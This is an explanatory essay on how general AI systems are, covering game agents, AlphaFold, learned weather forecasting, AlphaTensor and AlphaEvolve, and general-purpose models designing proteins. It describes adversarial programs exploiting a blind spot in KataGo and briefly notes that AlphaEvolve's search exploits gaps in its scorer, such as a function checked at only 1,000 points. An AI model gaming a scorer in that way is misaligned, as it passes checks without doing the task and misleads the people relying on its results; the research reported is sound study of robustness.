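AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match compared complete systems and not just methods. Even so, AlphaZero won without the knowledge programmers had spent decades putting into chess programs.

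### MuZero learns its own model of the game

AlphaZero needs a game's exact rules to simulate future moves. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learns a model and uses it to search. One part of its network turns the screen or board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third part estimates the best moves and the value from any hidden state. MuZero can then search several moves ahead without running the real game.

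During training, MuZero compares its predictions for the next five steps with what happened and with the results of its searches. Unlike MC-AIXI-CTW, it does not have to predict the next observation, so its hidden state can leave out anything that does not affect rewards, values or the choice of moves, such as background decoration.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and human testers score 100%. It trained on 20 billion frames of each game, which would take a person more than ten years of continuous play. A version that went back over its old games with a newer network reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play.

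MuZero's learned model was more useful for search in Go than in Atari games. In Go, the model still worked as well as the real rules when Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping after about 100 simulations. The researchers suspect that the model was less accurate in those games.

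### A general algorithm and a specialised player

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong. This is true of its learning algorithm, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the one that beat Stockfish at chess cannot play shogi. The designers of DQN and MuZero also trained a new network for every game.

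Universal intelligence is a measure of policies, and it could give very different scores to the trained player and the algorithm that trained it. The trained chess player would score about as low as Deep Blue, because it too can only play chess. The algorithm can also be scored as a policy if it starts untrained in each environment and the score includes everything it does from its first random move.

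Suppose three games have equal weight, and each spreads a total reward of 1 evenly over the agent's life. A player trained on one game gets 1 in that game and nothing in the others, for a total of 1. An algorithm that gets nothing for the first quarter of each life and then plays perfectly gets 0.75 in each game, for a total of 2.25. But if the games gave out all their reward in the first quarter, the algorithm would get nothing, and the trained player would still get 1. An agent that needs 20 billion frames to learn a game would miss most of the reward in any environment that gives it out sooner.

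AlphaZero's algorithm could not run in most of the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula, because it needs the rules in advance and has to play both sides. In their framework, an opponent is part of the environment. MuZero comes closer, since it learns Atari games from the screen and the score. But its training depends on starting a new game after every defeat, and the formula gives an agent only one run in each environment, with no restarts. Engineers also have to choose how to represent each new game's observations and actions. These programs are good evidence that one method can learn many games, but not that it would do well across computable environments.

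### Easier games that defeat trained agents

A trained agent could still have some breadth if it coped with changes to its game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this by making Atari games easier. They overwrote values in the console's memory during play to stop the cars in a road-crossing game, or to remove dangerous animals from another. Making the games harder would have been less informative, because people struggle with such changes too.

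Agents trained to play Pong learned to rely on a shortcut. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the agents could work out the ball's height from that paddle. When researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, the agents played much worse, although the ball behaved as before. Maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the agents had not revealed the shortcut, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch.

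Every type of agent that Blüml and colleagues tested lost much of its score on the changed games. IMPALA, the most robust agent that learned from pixels, still averaged above expert players but lost more than half its performance in 10 of 15 games. Agents given a list of objects instead of pixels could ignore colour changes, and the best lost about 20% overall. However, these agents still did badly after most changes to how a game worked.

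About 130 people each practised one of the same 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played the changed version. Their scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, but fell markedly only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. The comparison favours people in some respects, because they could keep learning during the changed game while the agents' networks stayed fixed, and because the researchers had chosen changes that most agents handled badly. Neither advantage explains why an agent would do worse when a game becomes easier.

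*HackAtari* (2024) had earlier trained new agents on the changed games, and the agents learned to play them well. The learning algorithms could therefore handle the changes, even though the networks they had produced for the original games could not.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Robust skill seems more likely in Go, because every opponent is already trying to find the program's weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

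The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with about a thousandth of KataGo's computing power. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired program and exposed a deeper fault. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounds it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

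This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than any person. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour even on a fast home computer. Yet the adversary plays so poorly that amateurs beat it, so a single scale of playing strength cannot rank amateurs, the adversary and KataGo.

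People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online, with no help from a computer. They won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

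The adversary gives a practical example of what Li and Teng found in theory, that a predictor can have a tiny average error and still make large errors in rare situations. Good players seldom build such rings, so the rings would hardly affect results in self-play. In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting about one training game in 1,250 from a ring position. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the trick.

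Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair, and new adversaries broke all of them:

- **More training on ring positions.** KataGo's developers went on adding positions and had more than doubled this training by the end of 2023. A new adversary won 65% of games against that version at 4,096 positions per move, though only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*. Another won 56% against the version of May 2024, even at 65,536. A further adversary found an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
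- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The final program rarely lost to the earlier adversaries. A fresh one, trained with less than 5% of its computing power, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. This fell to 4% at 4,096, as *Iterated adversarial training* reports, but the last adversary of the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536.
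- **A different kind of network.** All the affected programs used convolutional networks, which look for local patterns. The researchers trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it lost to the same trick.

The repairs helped, since most of the new adversaries won less often when the program searched more. But the programs learned particular rings and not the general rule that a surrounded ring is in danger, which human beginners grasp quickly. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents with the same blind spot gets little training that would correct it. The test is also severe, because the adversaries could practise against an opponent that never changed, whereas a person who lost several games to the same trick would start to watch for it.

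### One agent for many games

Several projects have tried to give one network the breadth that AlphaZero's algorithm has. Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, used the same network for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of them. But it learned by imitating recorded behaviour, much of it from specialist agents that had each mastered one task, so its breadth came mostly from the range of its training data.

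DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), from 2023, learned to adapt to new tasks by training on an enormous variety of small tasks in a simulated world. It had several attempts at each task and a memory that lasted from one attempt to the next. It could work out the hidden rules of a new task within a few attempts, about as fast as people did. It kept what it found out in this memory, and its network did not change. All the tasks came from the same simulated world, so the experiment did not show whether AdA could adapt as quickly anywhere else.

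Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA as a shift away from mastering individual games. The system follows instructions such as "Gather wood" in many three-dimensional games, seeing only the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (2025) built the current version, SIMA 2, from a small model in Google's Gemini family, training it on recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first version and performed nearly as well as experienced players in the games it had trained on. Most of these tasks are short, and it remained weak at combat.

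Without the extra training, the small Gemini model succeeded in 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, so general knowledge alone was not enough. But after the training, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model in coding, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, but they show that teaching a network new skills can weaken the ones it has.

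The SIMA Team also tested two games that were not used in this training. In Minecraft, the first SIMA completed only two of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 2 completed 26 at least once. Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft, so ASKA, a Viking survival game that came out only in 2024, is a better test of unfamiliar surroundings. SIMA 2 beat the first version there by more than ten percentage points. People new to the games succeeded on their first attempts in roughly 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team judges that SIMA 2 is approaching this level, but the researchers had to limit the comparison to first attempts because the players had learned how the game worked after two or three tasks.

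SIMA 2 can also improve by practising. One Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, its scores rose above 50, the mark for success, and in some cases beat those of the human examples. Another Gemini model can suggest the tasks, so the method needs neither a built-in score nor a human teacher. It depends on the scoring model, since any behaviour that model overrates will become more common.

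New York University's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* reports that Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games there, found the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on several games had failed. Google DeepMind's next project uses EVE Online, a space game whose players have run their own economy and alliances for more than 20 years. Moufarek and Bolton write that an agent there would need to plan over months and learn new skills without losing old ones. The work starts on a separate copy of the game, away from the players.

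### Language models against chess engines

The general-purpose language models of 2026 can play many games without special training for any of them. In Game Arena, a public contest run by Kaggle, Google's data science platform, they compete at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of persuasion in which villagers try to identify the liars among them. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf in early 2026. AlphaZero could not play Werewolf, because the game consists of conversation.

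The rankings compare language models only with one another. When the contest began in 2025, Google acknowledged in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading model "without a doubt". In July 2026, the university blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* reported that language models tested on chess still played at barely a novice level and sometimes made illegal moves because they lost track of the pieces.

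Stockfish's rating has passed 3,700, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much.

A language model can reach a high chess rating by using the output of a specialized chess network. Queen, which researchers at Princeton released in October 2026, is rated 2,697, the level of a grandmaster, and explains its moves in words. In Queen, a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero analyzes the position and passes its output to a small language model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the chess network alone is rated 2,987, so it should score about 84% against Queen. Without the chess network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

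## How did systems built for one scientific problem work, and what did they achieve?

Unlike games, scientific questions usually do not come with a score, so before a learning system can work on one, someone has to decide what counts as an answer and how to measure its quality. Researchers cannot score an answer to "How do proteins fold?" numerically, but they can compare the predicted position of every atom in a protein with its measured position. A system can answer this narrower question by predicting a protein's final shape, without describing the steps by which it folds.

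Many scientific systems also predict rather than act. A forecast does not change the weather, whereas AlphaGo's moves changed the positions it faced next. Prediction fits the agent loop as a single round in which the system observes data, acts by making a prediction and is rewarded for accuracy. Because the system does not need to explore, its designers can train it on records collected for other purposes.

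### Protein structure and its blind test

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, or residues, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported that biologists knew the structures of about 100,000 proteins but the amino acid sequences of billions.

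Since 1994, researchers have compared methods for predicting protein structures in a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, the organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have only just solved or are still working on. Teams submit their predictions before the structures are public, so no system can succeed by memorising the answers, and independent assessors score the predictions. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow progress until 2016, when difficult proteins were still out of reach. DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold in 2018 and a completely different system, AlphaFold 2, in 2020.

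### What AlphaFold 2 learns from related proteins

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for proteins related to the target protein, often from other species. It lines up their sequences in a table with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. The table gives clues to the protein's shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. For example, if a positively charged amino acid sits next to a negatively charged one, a mutation that reverses one charge can make the protein unstable unless the other charge also reverses.

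Suppose positions 10 and 50 have the charges (+1, −1), (−1, +1), (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) in four related proteins. The product is −1 in each protein, so the products add up to −4. If the charge at position 30 were unrelated to the charge at position 10, the products for those two positions would tend to cancel out. A total far from zero suggests that two positions are close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. Biologists used such correlations before AlphaFold. AlphaFold can also use the known structures of similar proteins, called templates, where they exist.

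### How the network builds a structure

The network keeps two tables, one for the related sequences and one for pairs of residues. For a protein with 300 residues, the pair table has 90,000 entries, each a list of numbers describing how two residues relate. A stack of 48 processing blocks, which Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer, updates both tables and passes information between them.

Each block updates the pair table by combining the entries for two positions in every sequence and adding up the results. This resembles the calculation with charges, except that training determines which features the network multiplies. The pair table also influences which positions the network compares when it updates the sequence table. A better estimate of which residues touch therefore improves the sequence table, which can then improve the estimate.

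The pair table also has to describe a shape that can exist in three dimensions. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. Each block corrects the entry for one side of such a triangle using the entries for the other two. The designers arranged the calculations so that the network could easily learn this rule about distances, rather than programming it in.

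A second part of the network turns the tables into a structure. It treats each residue as a small rigid triangle of atoms and starts with all the triangles at the same point, facing the same way. It then moves and rotates them in several steps. The triangles don't have to stay joined in a chain during this process, so the network can adjust one part of the protein without moving the rest. Small additional networks set the angles of the side chains (the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone) and estimate how accurate the prediction is at each residue.

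The output then goes back through the same network for further passes. Jumper and colleagues followed the process by extracting a structure after every block, which gave them 192 structures over four passes. For some proteins, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the structure changed several times and settled only near the end.

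In training, the score lines up the predicted and true structures on one residue at a time and measures how far each atom is from its correct place. A mirror image of the true structure would have the correct distances between atoms, but it would score badly because it can't be lined up with the true structure.

### Accuracy at CASP14

The 2020 contest, CASP14, tested 146 entries. Jumper and colleagues compared them on 87 protein domains, sections of a protein that fold more or less independently. AlphaFold 2's median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, and the next best method's was 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. With the side chains included, the median errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. The backbone measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each structure, which can hide real mistakes. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the totals by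 which CASP ranked the teams, 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up.

AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on proteins outside the contest. Its median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 chains published after its training data ended and with no close match in that data. It also estimated its own accuracy fairly well, so a biologist can tell which parts of a prediction to trust. A prediction for a chain of 384 residues took about a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the database search. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

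### The data and knowledge behind AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally solved protein structures, unlike AlphaZero, which learned to play chess without human examples. Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go* that the achievement built on decades of such experimental work. AlphaFold 2 also searches databases for related proteins, and one of these databases covers 2.2 billion sequences. Its designers built in knowledge of geometry and protein evolution, which helped the network learn from a limited number of structures.

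To get more training data, Jumper and colleagues had a first version of the network predict the structures of about 356,000 proteins whose shapes nobody had measured. They trained the final network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from measured structures. They hid or changed parts of the input so that the new network could not just copy the first one's predictions. Training on the predicted structures in this way raised the final network's accuracy considerably.

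AlphaFold 2 depends on related sequences. Its accuracy falls substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 of them, and finding more than 100 adds little. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large databases, its average score at CASP14 fell by 6.1 points on GDT, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many residues are near their correct positions. Most proteins were hardly affected, but a few lost more than 20 points. AlphaFold 2 was also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein.

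AlphaFold 2 is a task-specific system that predicts the structures of a wide range of proteins, including those from bacteria, plants and people, without further training. It can't predict how fast a protein folds or do unrelated tasks such as playing noughts and crosses.

### What AlphaFold 3 changed

Proteins work by binding to other molecules, which AlphaFold 2 did not model. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced AlphaFold 3 in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The model predicts the joint structure of proteins with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* explains that it replaces the Evoformer with a simpler module, the Pairformer, which operates mainly on the pair table.

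AlphaFold 3 also produces structures in a new way, called diffusion. During training, the designers add random noise to the positions of the atoms in known structures, and the network learns to remove it. To predict a structure, the network starts with atoms in random positions and removes the noise step by step. This works for any molecule because it does not rely on the triangles of backbone atoms that only proteins have. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction* reports that AlphaFold 3 places small molecules in proteins much more accurately than traditional docking software and is notably better than its predecessor at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. However, a diffusion model can wrongly predict an orderly structure for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape.

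### Weather forecasts one step at a time

Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell on a supercomputer. They do not automatically improve as records of past weather accumulate. *GraphCast* (2022), from DeepMind, describes a neural network that learns to forecast from those records.

GraphCast takes in two descriptions of the global atmosphere, one from now and one from six hours ago, and predicts how each value will change over the next six hours:

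next state = current state + f(current state, previous state)

where f is the network. It then treats its own prediction as the current state and repeats the step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast. Each state covers about a million points on the globe, with 227 numbers for each point, such as the temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. The network passes information between neighbouring points and also along longer links, so that a storm over one ocean can affect the forecast for another within a few steps.

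Small errors can grow when a model runs on its own output. An error that increased by 5% at each step would be seven times as large after 40 steps. The designers also trained GraphCast on sequences of up to 12 steps to teach it to keep its errors from building up.

GraphCast makes a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute. It beat the best conventional single-forecast system on 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered different variables, heights and numbers of days ahead. GraphCast calculates the forecast without a physics-based model, but it still depends on one for its data. It learned from a reconstruction of past weather in which such a model helped fill the gaps between observations, and a learned forecast usually starts from an estimate of today's weather made in the same way.

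### From a single forecast to an ensemble

Training GraphCast to reduce its squared error made its longer forecasts too smooth. Suppose the temperature in ten days is equally likely to be 10 or 20 degrees. A forecast of 15 always has a squared error of 25. A forecast that picks 10 or 20 at random has a squared error of 0 or 100, which averages 50. Training therefore favours 15, a temperature that will not occur.

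Forecasters deal with this uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained its learned ensemble with a score that rewards a realistic spread. In its simplest form, the network makes two forecasts, and the score is their average distance from what happened minus half the distance between them. Lower scores are better. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 10 or 20. Two forecasts of 15 always score 5. If each forecast instead picks 10 or 20 independently at random, both are wrong a quarter of the time and score 10, and otherwise they score 0. The average is 2.5, so the score favours forecasts of weather that could really happen.

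The network has 229 million adjustable numbers and a resolution of about 30 kilometres, according to ECMWF's newsletter. Random noise inside the network makes each forecast different, so forecasters can generate as many as they need.

ECMWF began issuing single learned forecasts in February 2025 and added an ensemble of 51 in July. The learned forecasts improved on physics-based models by up to 20% on measures such as surface temperature (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF reports that their errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than those of its physics-based system. Rain forecasts are about 10% better, which is equivalent to forecasting half a day to a day further ahead. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) confirms that the learned forecasts are better for most variables. ECMWF still runs both systems. AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting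 systems IFS and AIFS to go live* describes a 2026 upgrade to both, which included the first learned forecasts of waves and snow cover.

Learned models have had more trouble predicting the strength of tropical cyclones than their location. The University of Miami (2026) reports on a study in which the average of ECMWF's learned ensemble often located developing storms more accurately than physics-based forecasts did, though the researcher Sharanya Majumdar recommends using the two together. In July 2026, ECMWF's learned forecasts underestimated the strength of Hurricane Fausto, while a version with a learned correction closely followed the storm's actual development, according to ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*.

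More specialised training data can also help. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones learned from a database of past cyclones as well as global weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as leading systems' forecasts made a day or more later, according to the abstract in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*.

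### Matrix multiplication as a game

For some mathematical problems, a program can check any answer exactly, so a system can learn by searching for solutions instead of studying records. One of these problems is how to multiply two matrices, or grids of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. The method taught in schools takes eight multiplications for 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, plus some extra additions. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 49 multiplications instead of 64.

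AlphaTensor, which DeepMind presented in *Nature* in 2022, turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table that records which products of numbers from the two matrices belong in each place of the answer. For 2 × 2 matrices, it has 64 entries, eight of them 1 and the rest 0. In each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, *u*, *v* and *w*, and subtracts *uᵢ* · *vⱼ* · *wₖ* from the entry at position (*i*, *j*, *k*). The player wins when every entry is 0. Each move corresponds to one multiplication in the final method and loses the player one point, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores highest.

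The school method removes a single 1 in each move and takes eight moves. Strassen's method takes seven, although some of its moves put new numbers where there were zeros. A player that only tried to clear as many entries as possible at each move could therefore miss Strassen's method. For 4 × 4 matrices, the three lists contain 48 numbers, and AlphaTensor allowed five values for each, so there are more than 10³³ possible moves.

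AlphaTensor used a network and tree search like AlphaZero's, but its network suggested only a small sample of moves because there were too many to list. It also trained on artificial examples, which are easy to make because adding up a few randomly chosen moves produces a board that those same moves will clear.

The system found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, the system reduced the number of multiplications needed for the product of a 4 × 5 matrix and a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. Its best method for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 took 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved that method to use 95.

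### AlphaEvolve and the need for a scorer

AlphaTensor could play only the game its designers had built for it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on any problem for which someone can write a program that scores the answers. It keeps a population of programs, each of which represents a possible solution. In each round, a language model changes some of the better programs, the scorer evaluates the results, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection.

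The language model can make changes that a purely random search would almost never find, such as replacing one standard algorithm with another. Its mistakes do little harm because the scorer discards programs that don't work. With this method, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. It found the 48 products by improving a program that searched for them. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

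Other developers have reproduced much of this performance with open software, so the approach does not depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

AlphaEvolve is much broader than AlphaTensor, but people still have to turn each question into a task by supplying a description of the problem, a simple first program and the scorer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who spent many months on this, discovering requirements they had not thought to state and adjusting the score so that AlphaEvolve would find valid solutions. The search will find programs that exploit any gap in the scorer. For example, if a scorer checks a mathematical function at only 1,000 points, a program can get a high score with a function that breaks the rules everywhere in between. Many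 scientific questions have no automatic scorer, because the only way to test an answer is a slow experiment.

### Storms and binding sites unlike the training data

A forecast can be accurate on average because most days resemble earlier ones. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested what happens when a storm is stronger than any in the training data. They trained a version of FourCastNet, another learned weather model, on data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, then had it forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. It predicted that a storm was coming but greatly underestimated its strength.

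The model did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean in the training data. It could then forecast strong storms there to some extent, because it had learned about them elsewhere. It could apply a pattern in a new place, but it did not extend the pattern to storms stronger than those it had seen. This matters because a region may be at risk from a hurricane stronger than any it has recorded. Similar storms in other regions might prepare the model for that hurricane, but no training data can prepare it for a storm stronger than any on record anywhere.

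Another 2025 study, by Zhongwei Zhang, Sebastian Engelke and colleagues, supports the result by comparing forecasts of real record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based system beat GraphCast and the other learned models they tested, and the learned models did worse the further an event exceeded the old record. Physical equations still apply in conditions that have never occurred. The newer learned systems may do better, but an average improvement of 5–15% isn't evidence of that, because record-breaking events are too rare to affect the average much.

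Also in 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill ran a comparable test on AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems. They used a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. In one version, they replaced all the residues that hold ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the attraction between the protein and ATP. In another, they used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that filled the space where ATP normally sits. The systems mostly still placed ATP in its usual position, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

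A chemist would not expect ATP to bind in the same way after such changes. The systems seem to have relied on the rest of the sequence, which still resembled the sequences of proteins known to bind ATP at that site. Natural proteins rarely differ in this way, so this shortcut works well on ordinary test sets, much as the Pong agents did well by watching the opponent's paddle. The altered proteins are extreme cases, and some might not fold at all. But drug designers often want to know what a small change to a binding site will do, and a system can't be relied on for that if it misses the effect of large changes.

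### Proteins designed by general-purpose models

Protein design reverses structure prediction. The designer wants a new protein with a certain property, such as attaching to a target molecule, and has to find a shape and sequence that produce that property. Specialised networks have usually done this work. One of them, RFdiffusion, generates shapes by removing noise, as AlphaFold 3 does.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five human proteins. A partner company made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, each target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35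 were for a single target and another had only one.

In this experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed only the protein shapes. A specialised network called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, selected the designs to test. In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for proteins whose shapes were already known. For one target, 85% of the sequences bound to it, and for another, 62% did. GPT-6.2 also redesigned parts of antibodies, and about two thirds of those antibodies still bound. It has therefore succeeded at both proposing shapes and writing sequences, but in separate experiments.

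OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) and Faisal give these results:

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| New proteins that bound their target | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein around a given fragment, judged by computer | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Placing a small molecule in a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
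| Predicting a whole structure from its sequence (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The first row compares separate studies, and OpenAI points out that the success rate depends on how strictly researchers screen designs before testing and on what they count as binding. The 43.7% figure comes from an unreleased model, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same kind of task. Some of the computer-judged scores may partly reflect memorization, since the structures in those tests were public. The laboratory results are harder to explain that way, but they show only that the proteins attach to their targets, not that they would work as medicines.

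The last row shows the clearest gap. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) examined it by testing 12 general-purpose agents on predicting protein structures from a recent CASP contest without using other neural networks. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 on the GDT scale with access to protein databases and 24.1 without it. With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a similar known structure. When a search found no similar structure, they scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) likewise argues that these models depend on what they remember.

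Some general-purpose models may also have had specialised training. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave language models the start of little-studied protein sequences and asked for the next amino acid. The latest Claude models could predict it, even for proteins first published in August 2026, and Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein model in the comparison. GPT-6.2 showed no such ability. A language model trained on millions of protein sequences has learned much of what a specialised protein model learns, so its success is weak evidence that general reasoning can replace specialised training.

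General-purpose models can also do well by running specialised ones. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins that bound 14 of 15 targets, with success rates of roughly 22–35%. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) points out that Claude coordinated RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN and other existing tools, using a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that explained how to run such a project. *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (Wilke, 2026) credits the high success rate mainly to ESMFold2, which the prompt told Claude to use to score the designs.

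OpenAI's result shows that proposing a protein's shape no longer requires a network built for that purpose. A general-purpose model has the advantage that a biologist can specify in ordinary language where the protein should attach or how many coils it should have. Specialised systems are still needed to predict unfamiliar structures accurately and to decide which of many designs to make. For now, a better general-purpose model is likely to increase the use of specialised systems by letting people who are not experts in protein design run them.

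## How general are the language models and agents of 2026?

DeepMind had to train a new AlphaZero network for each board game, whereas the OpenAI models that designed proteins also write software and prove theorems. Their range begins with learning to predict text.

### From predicting text to doing many tasks

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. The human writing it trains on includes translations, legal arguments, computer code and worked solutions. A network has to store a fact to predict what follows "The capital of Peru is", and following the argument helps it predict the last line of a proof. Training strengthens any internal calculation that improves the predictions, and calculations that help with many kinds of text improve them most. This explanation does not depend on the disputed idea that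 language models approximate Solomonoff induction.

A language model gets its task from the prompt. AlphaZero's chess network can only take in a chess position, but a language model can take in a description of almost any task. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to the network. Given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a good predictor continues with "pain", because the list pairs English words with their French translations.

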